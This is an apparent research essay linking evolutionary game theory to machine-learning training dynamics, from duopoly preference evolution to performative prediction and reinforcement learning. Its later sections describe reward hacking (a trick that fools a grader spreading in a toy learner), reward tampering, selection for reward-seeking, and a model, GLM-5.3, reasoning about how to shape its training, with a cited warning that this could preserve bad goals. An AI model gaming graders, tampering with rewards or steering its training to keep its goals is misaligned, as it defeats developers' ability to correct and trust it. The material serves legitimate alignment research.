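The proof also requires that players can adjust their actions by small amounts. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Someone who gets an extra 0.1 of satisfaction from cooperating will still defect, so this distortion changes nobody's behaviour.

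### Where selection stops

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, worked out where selection leads if everyone's preferences can evolve. In their model, players from a large population meet at random in pairs, and types with a higher average payoff always grow faster. (This excludes the dynamics under which the feeble twin survived.)

In the duopoly, the most profitable bonus against a rival whose bonus is t is (1 − t)/4. Suppose the population starts with bonuses between 0 and 0.5. The best replies to these all lie between 0.125 and 0.25. Selection eliminates any firm outside that range, because it does worse against every rival than a firm at the nearer end. Against the firms that remain, the best replies lie between 0.1875 and 0.219. The range keeps shrinking until every firm has a bonus of 0.2.

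Each firm then produces 0.4 and earns 0.08. Two profit maximizers would earn 0.111 each, but a lone profit maximizer in this population would earn only 0.071. Selection therefore eliminates profit maximizers even though a population of them would earn more.

The bonus could equally be a false belief that buyers will pay 0.2 more than they will. Selection then favours overconfidence, whereas in complete markets it favoured accurate beliefs. Heifetz and colleagues explain that their method gives a similar result for a model by Albert Kyle and Albert Wang, in which two informed traders move the price of an asset.

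If firms instead vary in how much they care about each other's profit, the stable type in this duopoly is spiteful and acts as if it lost a third of whatever its rival earns. Two such firms produce 0.375 each and earn 0.094 each. In games where players help each other, selection can favour altruism. Suppose the basic return to effort is 1 per unit, its cost is the effort squared, and each unit of one player's effort adds 0.4 to what the other earns per unit of effort. The population converges to players who value their partner's payoff a quarter as much as their own, because partners respond to extra effort with more effort. Two such altruists earn 0.40 each, compared with 0.39 each for two selfish players.

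### What the rival has to see

All these results require opponents to react to a player's preferences. If the preferences are completely hidden, a firm with a bonus of t loses t²/4 and gains nothing. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, among others, showed that payoff maximization is evolutionarily stable in that case.

Heifetz and colleagues also analysed cases in between. If firms can see each other's preferences in only some of their encounters, and ρ is the share in which they can't, the bonus in the duopoly converges to

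2(1 − ρ) / (10 − ρ).

This is 0.2 if preferences are always visible, 0.105 if they are visible half the time and 0.022 if they are visible a tenth of the time. Selection thus produces players who nearly maximize profit when preferences are rarely visible, but they maximize it exactly only when preferences are never visible.

A firm would do best to appear to have distorted preferences while secretly maximizing profit. If any firm could do this without a penalty, rivals would learn to ignore appearances, and looking distorted would bring no advantage. The economist Robert Frank argued that faking puts living things at a disadvantage. A person who could suppress a blush while lying would need conscious control over reactions that are normally automatic, and might then react more slowly to a predator. In one version of the duopoly, the cost of faking is the square of the difference between the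 bonus a firm displays and its real one. The population converges to a real bonus of 0.163 and a displayed bonus of 0.204, so firms exaggerate a real distortion.

If the firms meet repeatedly, the firm with the 0.25 bonus can gain even when its rival can't see its preferences. Suppose each firm chooses its preferred reply to the other's last output. The firm with the bonus earns 0.095 in the first round, when the rival still produces 1/3. The rival then cuts its output to 0.271, and over later rounds the two outputs approach 0.5 and 0.25. From the second round on, the firm with the bonus earns more than 0.111. The assumption of independent choices fails here because the rival reacts to past choices.

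This makes visible preferences less necessary, but it also weakens the case for distorted ones. A profit maximizer who understood how the rival adjusts could produce 0.5 every round and earn 0.125 without distorted preferences. The bonus gives an advantage over profit maximizers who think one round ahead, but not over those who choose the best policy for the whole series.

### Recognizing one's own kind

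The distortions so far have all come from a single family, such as bonuses of different sizes. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya allowed every possible utility function, in games with finitely many actions. They found that when preferences are visible, a population can't be stable if its members could all do better by acting differently.

The argument is known as the secret handshake. In a population where everyone defects in the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1. Newcomers who cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else get 1 against the defectors and 2 when they meet each other, so they spread. The same strategy would work against the firms with a bonus of 0.2. Newcomers could produce 0.4 against those firms and earn the usual 0.08, but produce 0.25 against each other and earn 0.125.

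Even rare observations of an opponent's preferences can be enough if they reveal those preferences fully, because a newcomer loses nothing by defecting whenever it can't tell whom it has met. Pardo (2017) showed in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* that frequent but almost uninformative signals don't have this effect. While newcomers are rare, a weak signal that an opponent is a fellow newcomer usually comes from a defector, so anyone who cooperates in response will usually lose.

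Choosing partners also changes which preferences succeed. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) found that two classes of preferences that mix selfishness with a concern for efficiency can then prevail, rather than purely selfish or purely efficient ones, because they sustain efficient play and protect against exploitation. When players can't fully observe one another's preferences, only the class that combines efficiency with favouritism towards one's own group keeps its advantage.

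### Players who ignore their rivals

A profit maximizer earns less than the distorted firm because it cuts its own output in response to the other firm's higher output. A firm that always produced 1/3 would earn 0.069 against the firm with the 0.25 bonus, instead of 0.0625, and the firm with the bonus would earn 0.095. The distortion could not spread in a population of firms that always produced 1/3, because they would each earn 0.111 against one another.

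Models of evolving preferences usually leave out players like this because they assume that everyone chooses the best reply given some utility function. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, adds them to a population of players who care about each other's payoffs to varying degrees, in a class of games that includes this duopoly. The spiteful firms are then no longer the only stable type. A firm that always produces 0.375 does exactly as well among spiteful firms as they do, so selection doesn't remove it. A population of firms that always produce 1/3 is stable in the same weak sense.

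If working out the best reply lowers a player's payoff at all, then within a single game a type that always takes the same action does better than any type that maximizes, and the only stable type is the one that always produces 1/3. Selection then leads to an agent that behaves like a payoff maximizer but doesn't maximize anything.

The advantage can shift to maximizers when agents play many different games, because a fixed-action player needs a separate number for each game, whereas a maximizer can use the same utility function in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated small populations that played two games, one in which players harm each other and one in which they help each other. They set a penalty of 0.00001 for the ability to maximize and varied the penalty for each number a player had to store. With no penalty per number, most populations ended up with the ordinary equilibrium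 action in each game. With a penalty of 0.0015 per number, which is less than 1% of what two payoff maximizers earn in either game, every population converged to maximizers who cared about their opponents' payoffs. These were usually better off than payoff maximizers would have been, but not when 90% of the games played were the harmful one.

DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty per number may look unrealistically large, at 150 times the penalty for maximizing. They reply that an agent needs to develop a general decision procedure only once, but must learn a new habit for each situation and recognize when to use it. They also argue that the secret handshake is too complex to spread among players with simple fixed habits once complexity is penalized. The simulations show that a need for generality can lead to maximizers, but they don't establish that real penalties are large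 enough. When the two games were nearly the same, a single fixed action worked in both and the maximizers lost.

### When selection maximizes nothing

Selection is frequency-dependent when a type's success depends on how common the other types are. In the duopoly, a firm with a bonus of 0.3 earns 0.100 in a market full of firms with a bonus of 0.1, where the others earn 0.098 from each other. In a market full of firms with a bonus of 0.3, each earns 0.058, and a newcomer with a bonus of 0.1 earns 0.060, so each type spreads when it is rare. Selection therefore does not always increase some fixed quantity, because the type with more of it could never lose ground to the other.

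Rock-paper-scissors is a more extreme case. Paper spreads in a population of rock players, scissors in a population of paper players, and rock in a population of scissors players. No fixed quantity can increase at every step of this cycle, for the same reason that no utility function fits cyclic preferences.

Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and that the population follows the replicator dynamic. A rock player's average payoff is the share of scissors players minus the share of paper players. If half the population plays rock and a quarter plays each of the others, rock earns 0, paper earns 0.25 and scissors earns −0.25. Paper therefore spreads, followed by scissors and then rock. The product of the three shares never changes, so the population repeats the same cycle forever. Every win is someone else's loss, so the average payoff is always zero. If a win is instead worth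 more than 1, the population spirals in towards equal shares. If it is worth less than 1, the population spirals outwards, and each type in turn comes closer to taking over.

In *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996) identified exactly when selection maximizes something. They define a type's fitness as the long-run growth rate of a small group of that type in a given environment, which includes the other organisms. An established population neither grows nor shrinks in the long run, so its fitness is zero before and after any amount of evolution. Selection therefore can't steadily raise fitness in this sense.

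Metz and colleagues proved that selection maximizes a fixed quantity if and only if each type can be given a single score that alone determines, in each environment the residents could create, whether the type can grow, with higher scores always better. Equivalently, the environment must affect every type through a single measure of environmental quality. Suppose animals compete for one food and differ only in how much of it must be available for them to maintain their numbers. A population that needs 5 units eats the food down to 5. A type that needs only 3 can grow there, and it then eats the food down to 3, where the first type dies out. Selection favours the type that can live on the least food, so it also makes the environment as poor as possible. They call this a pessimization principle, and proved that a model has one if and only if selection maximizes some quantity. If there are two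 foods, one type may be better at living on the first and another on the second, and there may be no single measure of quality.

*Frequency dependence 3.0* (Metz and Geritz, 2016) calls selection frequency-independent if types can be ranked by which can invade which, and reports that such selection is very rare in realistic models. *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?* (Lehmann) concludes that selection at the genetic level maximizes the ability to invade, but that no simple and general goal describes what individuals evolve to pursue. *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2015) recommends looking for maximization principles that hold under particular conditions, and checking that those conditions held when a given trait evolved.

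A stable type can still be the best reply to its own population. For example, a bonus of 0.2 maximizes a firm's profit when every other firm has the same bonus, but not necessarily in other populations.

### What the survivors maximize

The firms with a bonus of 0.2 are coherent. Each consistently maximizes its profit plus 0.2 for every unit it sells, and these preferences can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Although selection rewarded only profit, someone who inferred a firm's goal from its choices would find that it also valued output for its own sake. It would therefore be a mistake to predict from what selection rewarded that the surviving firms maximized profit.

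Selection can therefore produce agents that consistently maximize something other than what it rewards. Heifetz and colleagues assume that every type maximizes some utility function and that selection only determines which one, so they don't prove that selection must produce maximizers. The work on complexity costs gives a reason to expect maximizers when agents face many different games, but not when they face only one. What agents maximize also depends on which distortions arise and how visible those distortions are. The original claim, that selection favours agents who maximize their real payoff, is most likely to hold for agents whose preferences nobody can see and whose past choices nobody reacts to.

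## A model that affects its own training

Machine learning is the main selection process that Wentworth's programme is meant to describe. In the simplest picture, a model has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program scores the model's outputs on a set of examples, adjusts the parameters to raise the average score, and repeats this many times. The designers fix the scoring rule and the examples in advance, and the model only receives the updates. If training works well, the final model scores about as well as any model of its kind can.

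This picture can fail in three ways when the model is part of the world. The model's outputs can change the data it later learns from, its actions can change the score, and it can influence the update itself. Most of the theory concerns the first.

### A forecast that draws a crowd

Suppose an app predicts how many customers a café will have in its quietest hour. People like company, so more of them come when the app predicts more. The average number of customers is 1 plus 0.5 times the prediction. Every month the app's makers retrain it on the last month's data to minimise the average squared error, so its new prediction is that month's average. If the app first predicts 0, its next predictions are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and they approach 2. A prediction of 2 brings an average of 2 customers, so retraining no longer changes it.

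If people respond more strongly, with 1.2 in place of 0.5, the predictions are 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keep growing until the café is full. The only self-fulfilling prediction would be −5, but the number of customers can't be negative, and retraining would move the predictions away from −5 anyway.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced this problem in *Performative Prediction*. They call a model performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data produced by deploying the stable one. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model. How weak the response must be depends on the shape of the error function. For squared error, it must be less than 1 for each unit of change in the prediction, which is why retraining converges at 0.5 but not at 1.2. In their simulated credit market, where applicants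 changed their details to suit the model, retraining settled when applicants responded weakly but not when they responded strongly.

Retraining can sometimes be made to work even when the response is stronger than 1. Suppose people avoid crowds, and the average is 10 minus 1.2 times the prediction. Starting from 4, retraining gives 5.2, 3.76 and 5.49, swinging further each time. If the makers moved the prediction only halfway to the new average each month, it would go from 4 to 4.6 and then to 4.54, and settle at about 4.55. Smaller steps don't help when people seek company and the response is stronger than 1, because every step moves the prediction away from the value at which it would be accurate.

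A stable model also needn't be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest error once each candidate is judged on the data that it would itself produce. In the first café, suppose customers arrive independently, so that the variance of their number equals its average. A prediction of θ then has an average squared error of

(1 + 0.5θ) + (1 − 0.5θ)²,

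where the first part is the variance and the second is the squared gap between the average and the prediction. At the stable prediction of 2, the error is 2. At a prediction of 1 it is only 1.75. The average number of customers is then 1.5, so the app is wrong on average, but it keeps the café quieter and the number of customers easier to predict.

Which prediction is selected depends on how selection works. Monthly retraining leads the app to predict 2, even if it starts at 1. A company that tried different fixed predictions in many similar towns and kept the most accurate would end up with 1. Both processes reward accuracy and measure error with the same formula, but the second also rewards the app for making people's behaviour more predictable.

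Finding the best model can be hard even when fitting any fixed set of data is easy. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that the error after deployment can have several separate low points even if the error on fixed data has only one, and gives conditions under which this doesn't happen. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022), the population's response depends on its present state as well as on the model. If the café's average moved only halfway each month towards the level that the latest prediction would eventually produce, retraining from a prediction of 1 would give 1.25 and then 1.44. The predictions would still converge to 2, but more slowly.

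In all these models, the app changes only the data, while the formula for error and the rule for retraining stay the same.

### Learners whose rewards depend on their policy

Reinforcement learning lets a model act, then makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. The standard theory allows the model's actions to affect what it sees next, but it assumes that the same action in the same situation has the same distribution of results whatever policy the model follows.

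Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse (2021) dropped this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. The title refers to a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, in which an agent can take either a closed box or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. In the version that suits a learner, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not how its random choices will turn out. If the agent takes only the closed box with probability q, that box contains the $1,000,000 with probability q.

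For any given q, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more on average than taking only the closed box. An agent that always takes only the closed box earns $1,000,000 every time, but whenever it experiments with taking both it earns $1,001,000, and this gives it a reason to switch. Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is optimal given that the agent has that policy. The best policy is always to take only the closed box, but it isn't ratifiable, whereas always taking both is ratifiable and earns $1,000.

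"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" proves that a common type of learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy. These learners estimate each action's value from experience, keep trying every action, and in the long run choose the actions with the highest estimates. A ratifiable policy, like the stable café forecast, is the best response to the conditions it creates. The best policy in Newcomb's problem isn't ratifiable, so these learners can't converge to it.

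Bell and colleagues also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that some learners can't reach one and so never converge. For example, suppose a delivery robot can take either of two roads, and a thief who can read its policy waits on the left road as often as the robot takes it. If the robot goes left with probability p, its deliveries succeed with probability 2p(1 − p), the same formula as for the agent with two buttons whose memory the environment kept erasing. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each road half the time, which succeeds half the time.

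Now suppose that the robot takes the road with the higher estimated value 99% of the time and the other road 1%. The thief nearly always waits on the favoured road, so that road's estimate falls until the other looks better. The robot then switches, and the cycle repeats forever. Over many months the robot may use the two roads equally, but fewer than 2% of its deliveries get through, because the thief always knows which road it currently favours. A robot that chose almost evenly whenever the two estimates were close could settle near a one-half chance of taking each road.

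Smoother choices don't always help. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that draws its moves from the agent's own policy, with 1 for a win and −10 for a loss, the only ratifiable policy plays each move a third of the time. If the agent drifts to 34% rock and 33% each of paper and scissors, scissors loses 3.07 a round on average, against 2.97 for rock and 2.96 for paper. The agent learns to play scissors less, which makes paper safer, and its policy moves further from equal shares. The population in the evolutionary version spiralled outwards for the same reason.

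Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) combined the two lines of work in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, where the deployed policy changes both the rewards and how the environment moves from state to state. They showed that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the training objective includes a term that keeps the policy from changing too abruptly.

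The learner in these problems can change its data and the reward that a given action brings, but not the rule that turns rewards into updates. It also doesn't plan to influence its training. The theorems concern learners that estimate the value of actions, whereas developers usually train language models by directly adjusting the probabilities of their outputs.

### The common behaviour gets more practice

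Even if nobody reads its policy, a model trained by reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts. Training can't reward a behaviour the model never tries, so the model's starting tendencies partly determine its training data.

The alignment research group Geodesic analysed this effect with a toy model. The learner has a number θᵢ for each action i and takes that action with a probability πᵢ proportional to e^θᵢ. Training changes θᵢ at the rate

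πᵢ × (reward for action i − average reward).

The factor in brackets is the action's advantage. The factor πᵢ reflects that the learner gets more practice at actions it takes more often.

Suppose two methods of solving a problem both earn a reward of 1, and failing earns 0. The learner initially uses the first method in 20% of attempts and the second in 10%, and fails in the other 70%. The two methods have the same advantage, 0.7, but the first gets an update twice as large. By the time the learner fails in 1% of attempts, it uses the first method about 14 times as often as the second. Geodesic proved that, of two equally good best actions, the more likely one always pulls further ahead. Under the replicator dynamic, the ratio would have stayed at two to one.

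If both methods start out equally likely, which one takes over depends on chance. In Geodesic's simulations, the first few sampled attempts often determined the outcome, although larger samples and smaller updates reduced the variation.

A learner can also pursue a worse behaviour for a long time. Suppose it solves 80% of the tasks it attempts honestly, while a trick that fools the grader always works, so honest attempts earn 0.8 on average and the trick earns 1. If it starts with 30% honest attempts, 10% tricks and 60% failures, the average reward is 0.34. The honest method's number grows at the rate 0.3 × 0.46 = 0.138 and the trick's at 0.1 × 0.66 = 0.066, so honesty pulls ahead at first. But once the failures have gone and the learner is honest 95% of the time, the average reward is 0.81, slightly more than honest attempts earn, and the trick starts to spread. Geodesic notes that in this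 model training eventually reaches the action with the highest reward, wherever it starts. A good starting point therefore protects the learner only if training stops before the trick takes over.

Geodesic applied the same equations to motives instead of actions. Two motives, such as helping the user and getting a high score, might lead to the same actions during training. The motive that is more common at the start then takes over, and no amount of training corrects this because the reward doesn't measure the difference. An observer who watches only the success rate can't tell which motive took over. The difference appears later, in situations where the two motives lead to different actions.

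Geodesic's learner determines how often each kind of attempt appears in its data, and so how large an update each behaviour gets, but the rewards and the update rule are fixed. Geodesic doesn't offer the model as proof that large language models behave this way. The model also assumes that practising one action teaches the learner nothing about similar ones, which is a major simplification. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a more general equation, in which an attempt's gain is proportional to its current probability multiplied by a sum over all possible attempts. Each term in the sum includes a factor for how strongly learning from one attempt carries over to the other, so a rare behaviour can benefit from the success of a related one.

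*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) supports both parts of this account with an experiment on games in which a key usually works but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. Models trained to imitate a collection of games copied its habits. When the switch was rare enough in the collection, reinforcement learning strengthened the old habit and left the models worse than before. When the switch made up 1 in 23 decisions, 9 out of 10 runs that used small groups of attempts learned it, and training closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy.

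The learning also spread between situations. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules during reinforcement learning, but its probability of switching under that rule still rose by 93 percentage points. How often a model tried the hammer in a particular decision barely predicted whether that decision improved. Improvement depended on whether the model had discovered anywhere in the run that switching earns more reward. Here too, the model influenced its training data but not its score.

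*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) looks for regularities that don't depend on a particular starting habit. It relates the policies that training favours to their regret and complexity, and measures complexity by the shape of the regret function around a policy. The theory predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. In a small grid world, regret did fall, in sudden steps, while complexity rose. The theory takes the regret function as given, so it assumes that the model can't change it.

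### Does training select for wanting reward?

A model can earn a lot of reward without having reward as a goal, or even representing it. It could have learned a separate good habit for every training task. Training might instead produce models that reason about what will be rewarded. Whether it does depends on which "cognitive patterns", as some alignment researchers call them, training selects. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation inside an AI that influences the AI's actions and can gain or lose influence through selection.

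*Physics of RL* gives a simple mathematical model that sorts every attempt at a task into one of two branches, according to whether the model being trained reasons about how to get reward or just does the task. Each branch has its own level of skill, which improves in proportion to how often the trained model uses that branch. The branch that gets more reward becomes more common, much as in the replicator dynamic.

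In a single environment, reasoning about reward can win out over the direct approach in two ways. It can work better from the start, as long as the direct approach doesn't catch up first, or it can start no better but improve fast enough to overtake it. The direct approach has the advantage of more practice, 99 times as much if the model reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts.

Training in more environments can remove this advantage. Suppose a model trains in 100 environments, and skill at working out what earns reward transfers fully between them, while direct skills don't transfer at all. Reasoning about reward in 1% of attempts across all the environments then gives the model as much practice at it as doing so in every attempt in one environment. *Physics of RL* finds that even if reasoning about reward is very rare at the start of training, enough variety in the environments can make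 it dominant by the end. On a log-log plot, the variety required rises roughly linearly as the initial probability of such reasoning falls.

This conclusion assumes that thinking about reward improves performance on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as direct skills do. The model also assumes that improving at a task in one of these ways doesn't help with the other, which its author considers unrealistic. A commenter objected that it leaves out the drawbacks of reasoning about reward. If this reasoning only adds a step to skills that the AI needs anyway, training might favour improving those skills directly. Another reader noted that other general abilities, such as arithmetic, also carry over between environments, so a variety of environments alone doesn't favour reward-seeking in particular.

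In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed a broader framework, the Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies which pressures in training make a trait more or less common, a question researchers had mostly argued about in words. They tested it on several training set-ups and models. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* agrees on the direction of this effect.

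In both accounts, the model affects its training through the mix of behaviours it produces, and the pressure comes from the training set-up. *Physics of RL* includes no way for the model to change the reward. A model it classes as reward-seeking tries to find out what the grader rewards and provides it, but does not try to change the grader. One commenter argued that this misses a distinction between a model that treats the grading process as fixed and one that treats it as another part of the world to optimize.

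Experiments so far give mixed evidence about whether real training has this effect. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists a July 2026 study with OpenAI which found that production reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking. The experimenters took versions of one model from different points in its training and used artificial documents to teach each version that its grader and another authority, such as its users, preferred different things. Later versions more often did what the grader preferred. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Both results could hold if the effect depends on the kind or amount of training, as both theories suggest, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

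### When the model can reach the score

A score stored on a computer is part of the world, and a capable agent may be able to alter it. According to OpenAI, AI agents changed some of an evaluation's settings in July 2026. The theories above don't cover such actions, but Geodesic's update rule shows that these actions could affect training in two very different ways.

Suppose a training program compares four attempts at a task, two successful and two not, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. It makes attempts that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If the third attempt falsifies its own reward, the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the program strengthens the falsification as much as the honest successes. Tampering of this kind spreads like any other successful behaviour. But if the third attempt sets all four rewards to 1, every attempt earns exactly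 the average, so the program changes nothing.

Changing every attempt's score can therefore stop training, but training doesn't favour this tampering, because the attempt that does it gains no advantage over the others. A model would be likely to tamper regularly only for some other reason, such as wanting to keep its present goals, as the clock-repairing robot did when it refused a new one.

Some models now reason about how training will change them, though they know much less about it than the robot did. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally does this in tests that mention neither training nor future models. It sometimes reasons that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and factors this into its decision. In these examples, it seemed to believe that the goals it was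 protecting were the ones its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit came from reasoning about reward during reinforcement learning. They warn that the same reasoning could help a model with bad goals preserve them by behaving well in training.

A model that reasons this way is trying to affect its update by choosing its data. Højmark and Newman's examples don't show that this works. The experiment with the key and the hammer gives one reason to doubt it, because a model's behaviour can change a great deal in situations where it never tried the new action. To protect a tendency from training, a model would have to predict how learning in one situation carries over to others, and its developers can't yet do that reliably either.

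The claim that training produces the highest-scoring model therefore holds only under restrictive conditions. If the data change in response to the model, training may settle on a model that suits the conditions it has created, even though another would score higher, or training may never settle. When the data come only from the model's own attempts, Geodesic's learner does reach the highest reward if training lasts long enough. But its starting habits determine what it does before then and which of several equally rewarded motives it ends up with.
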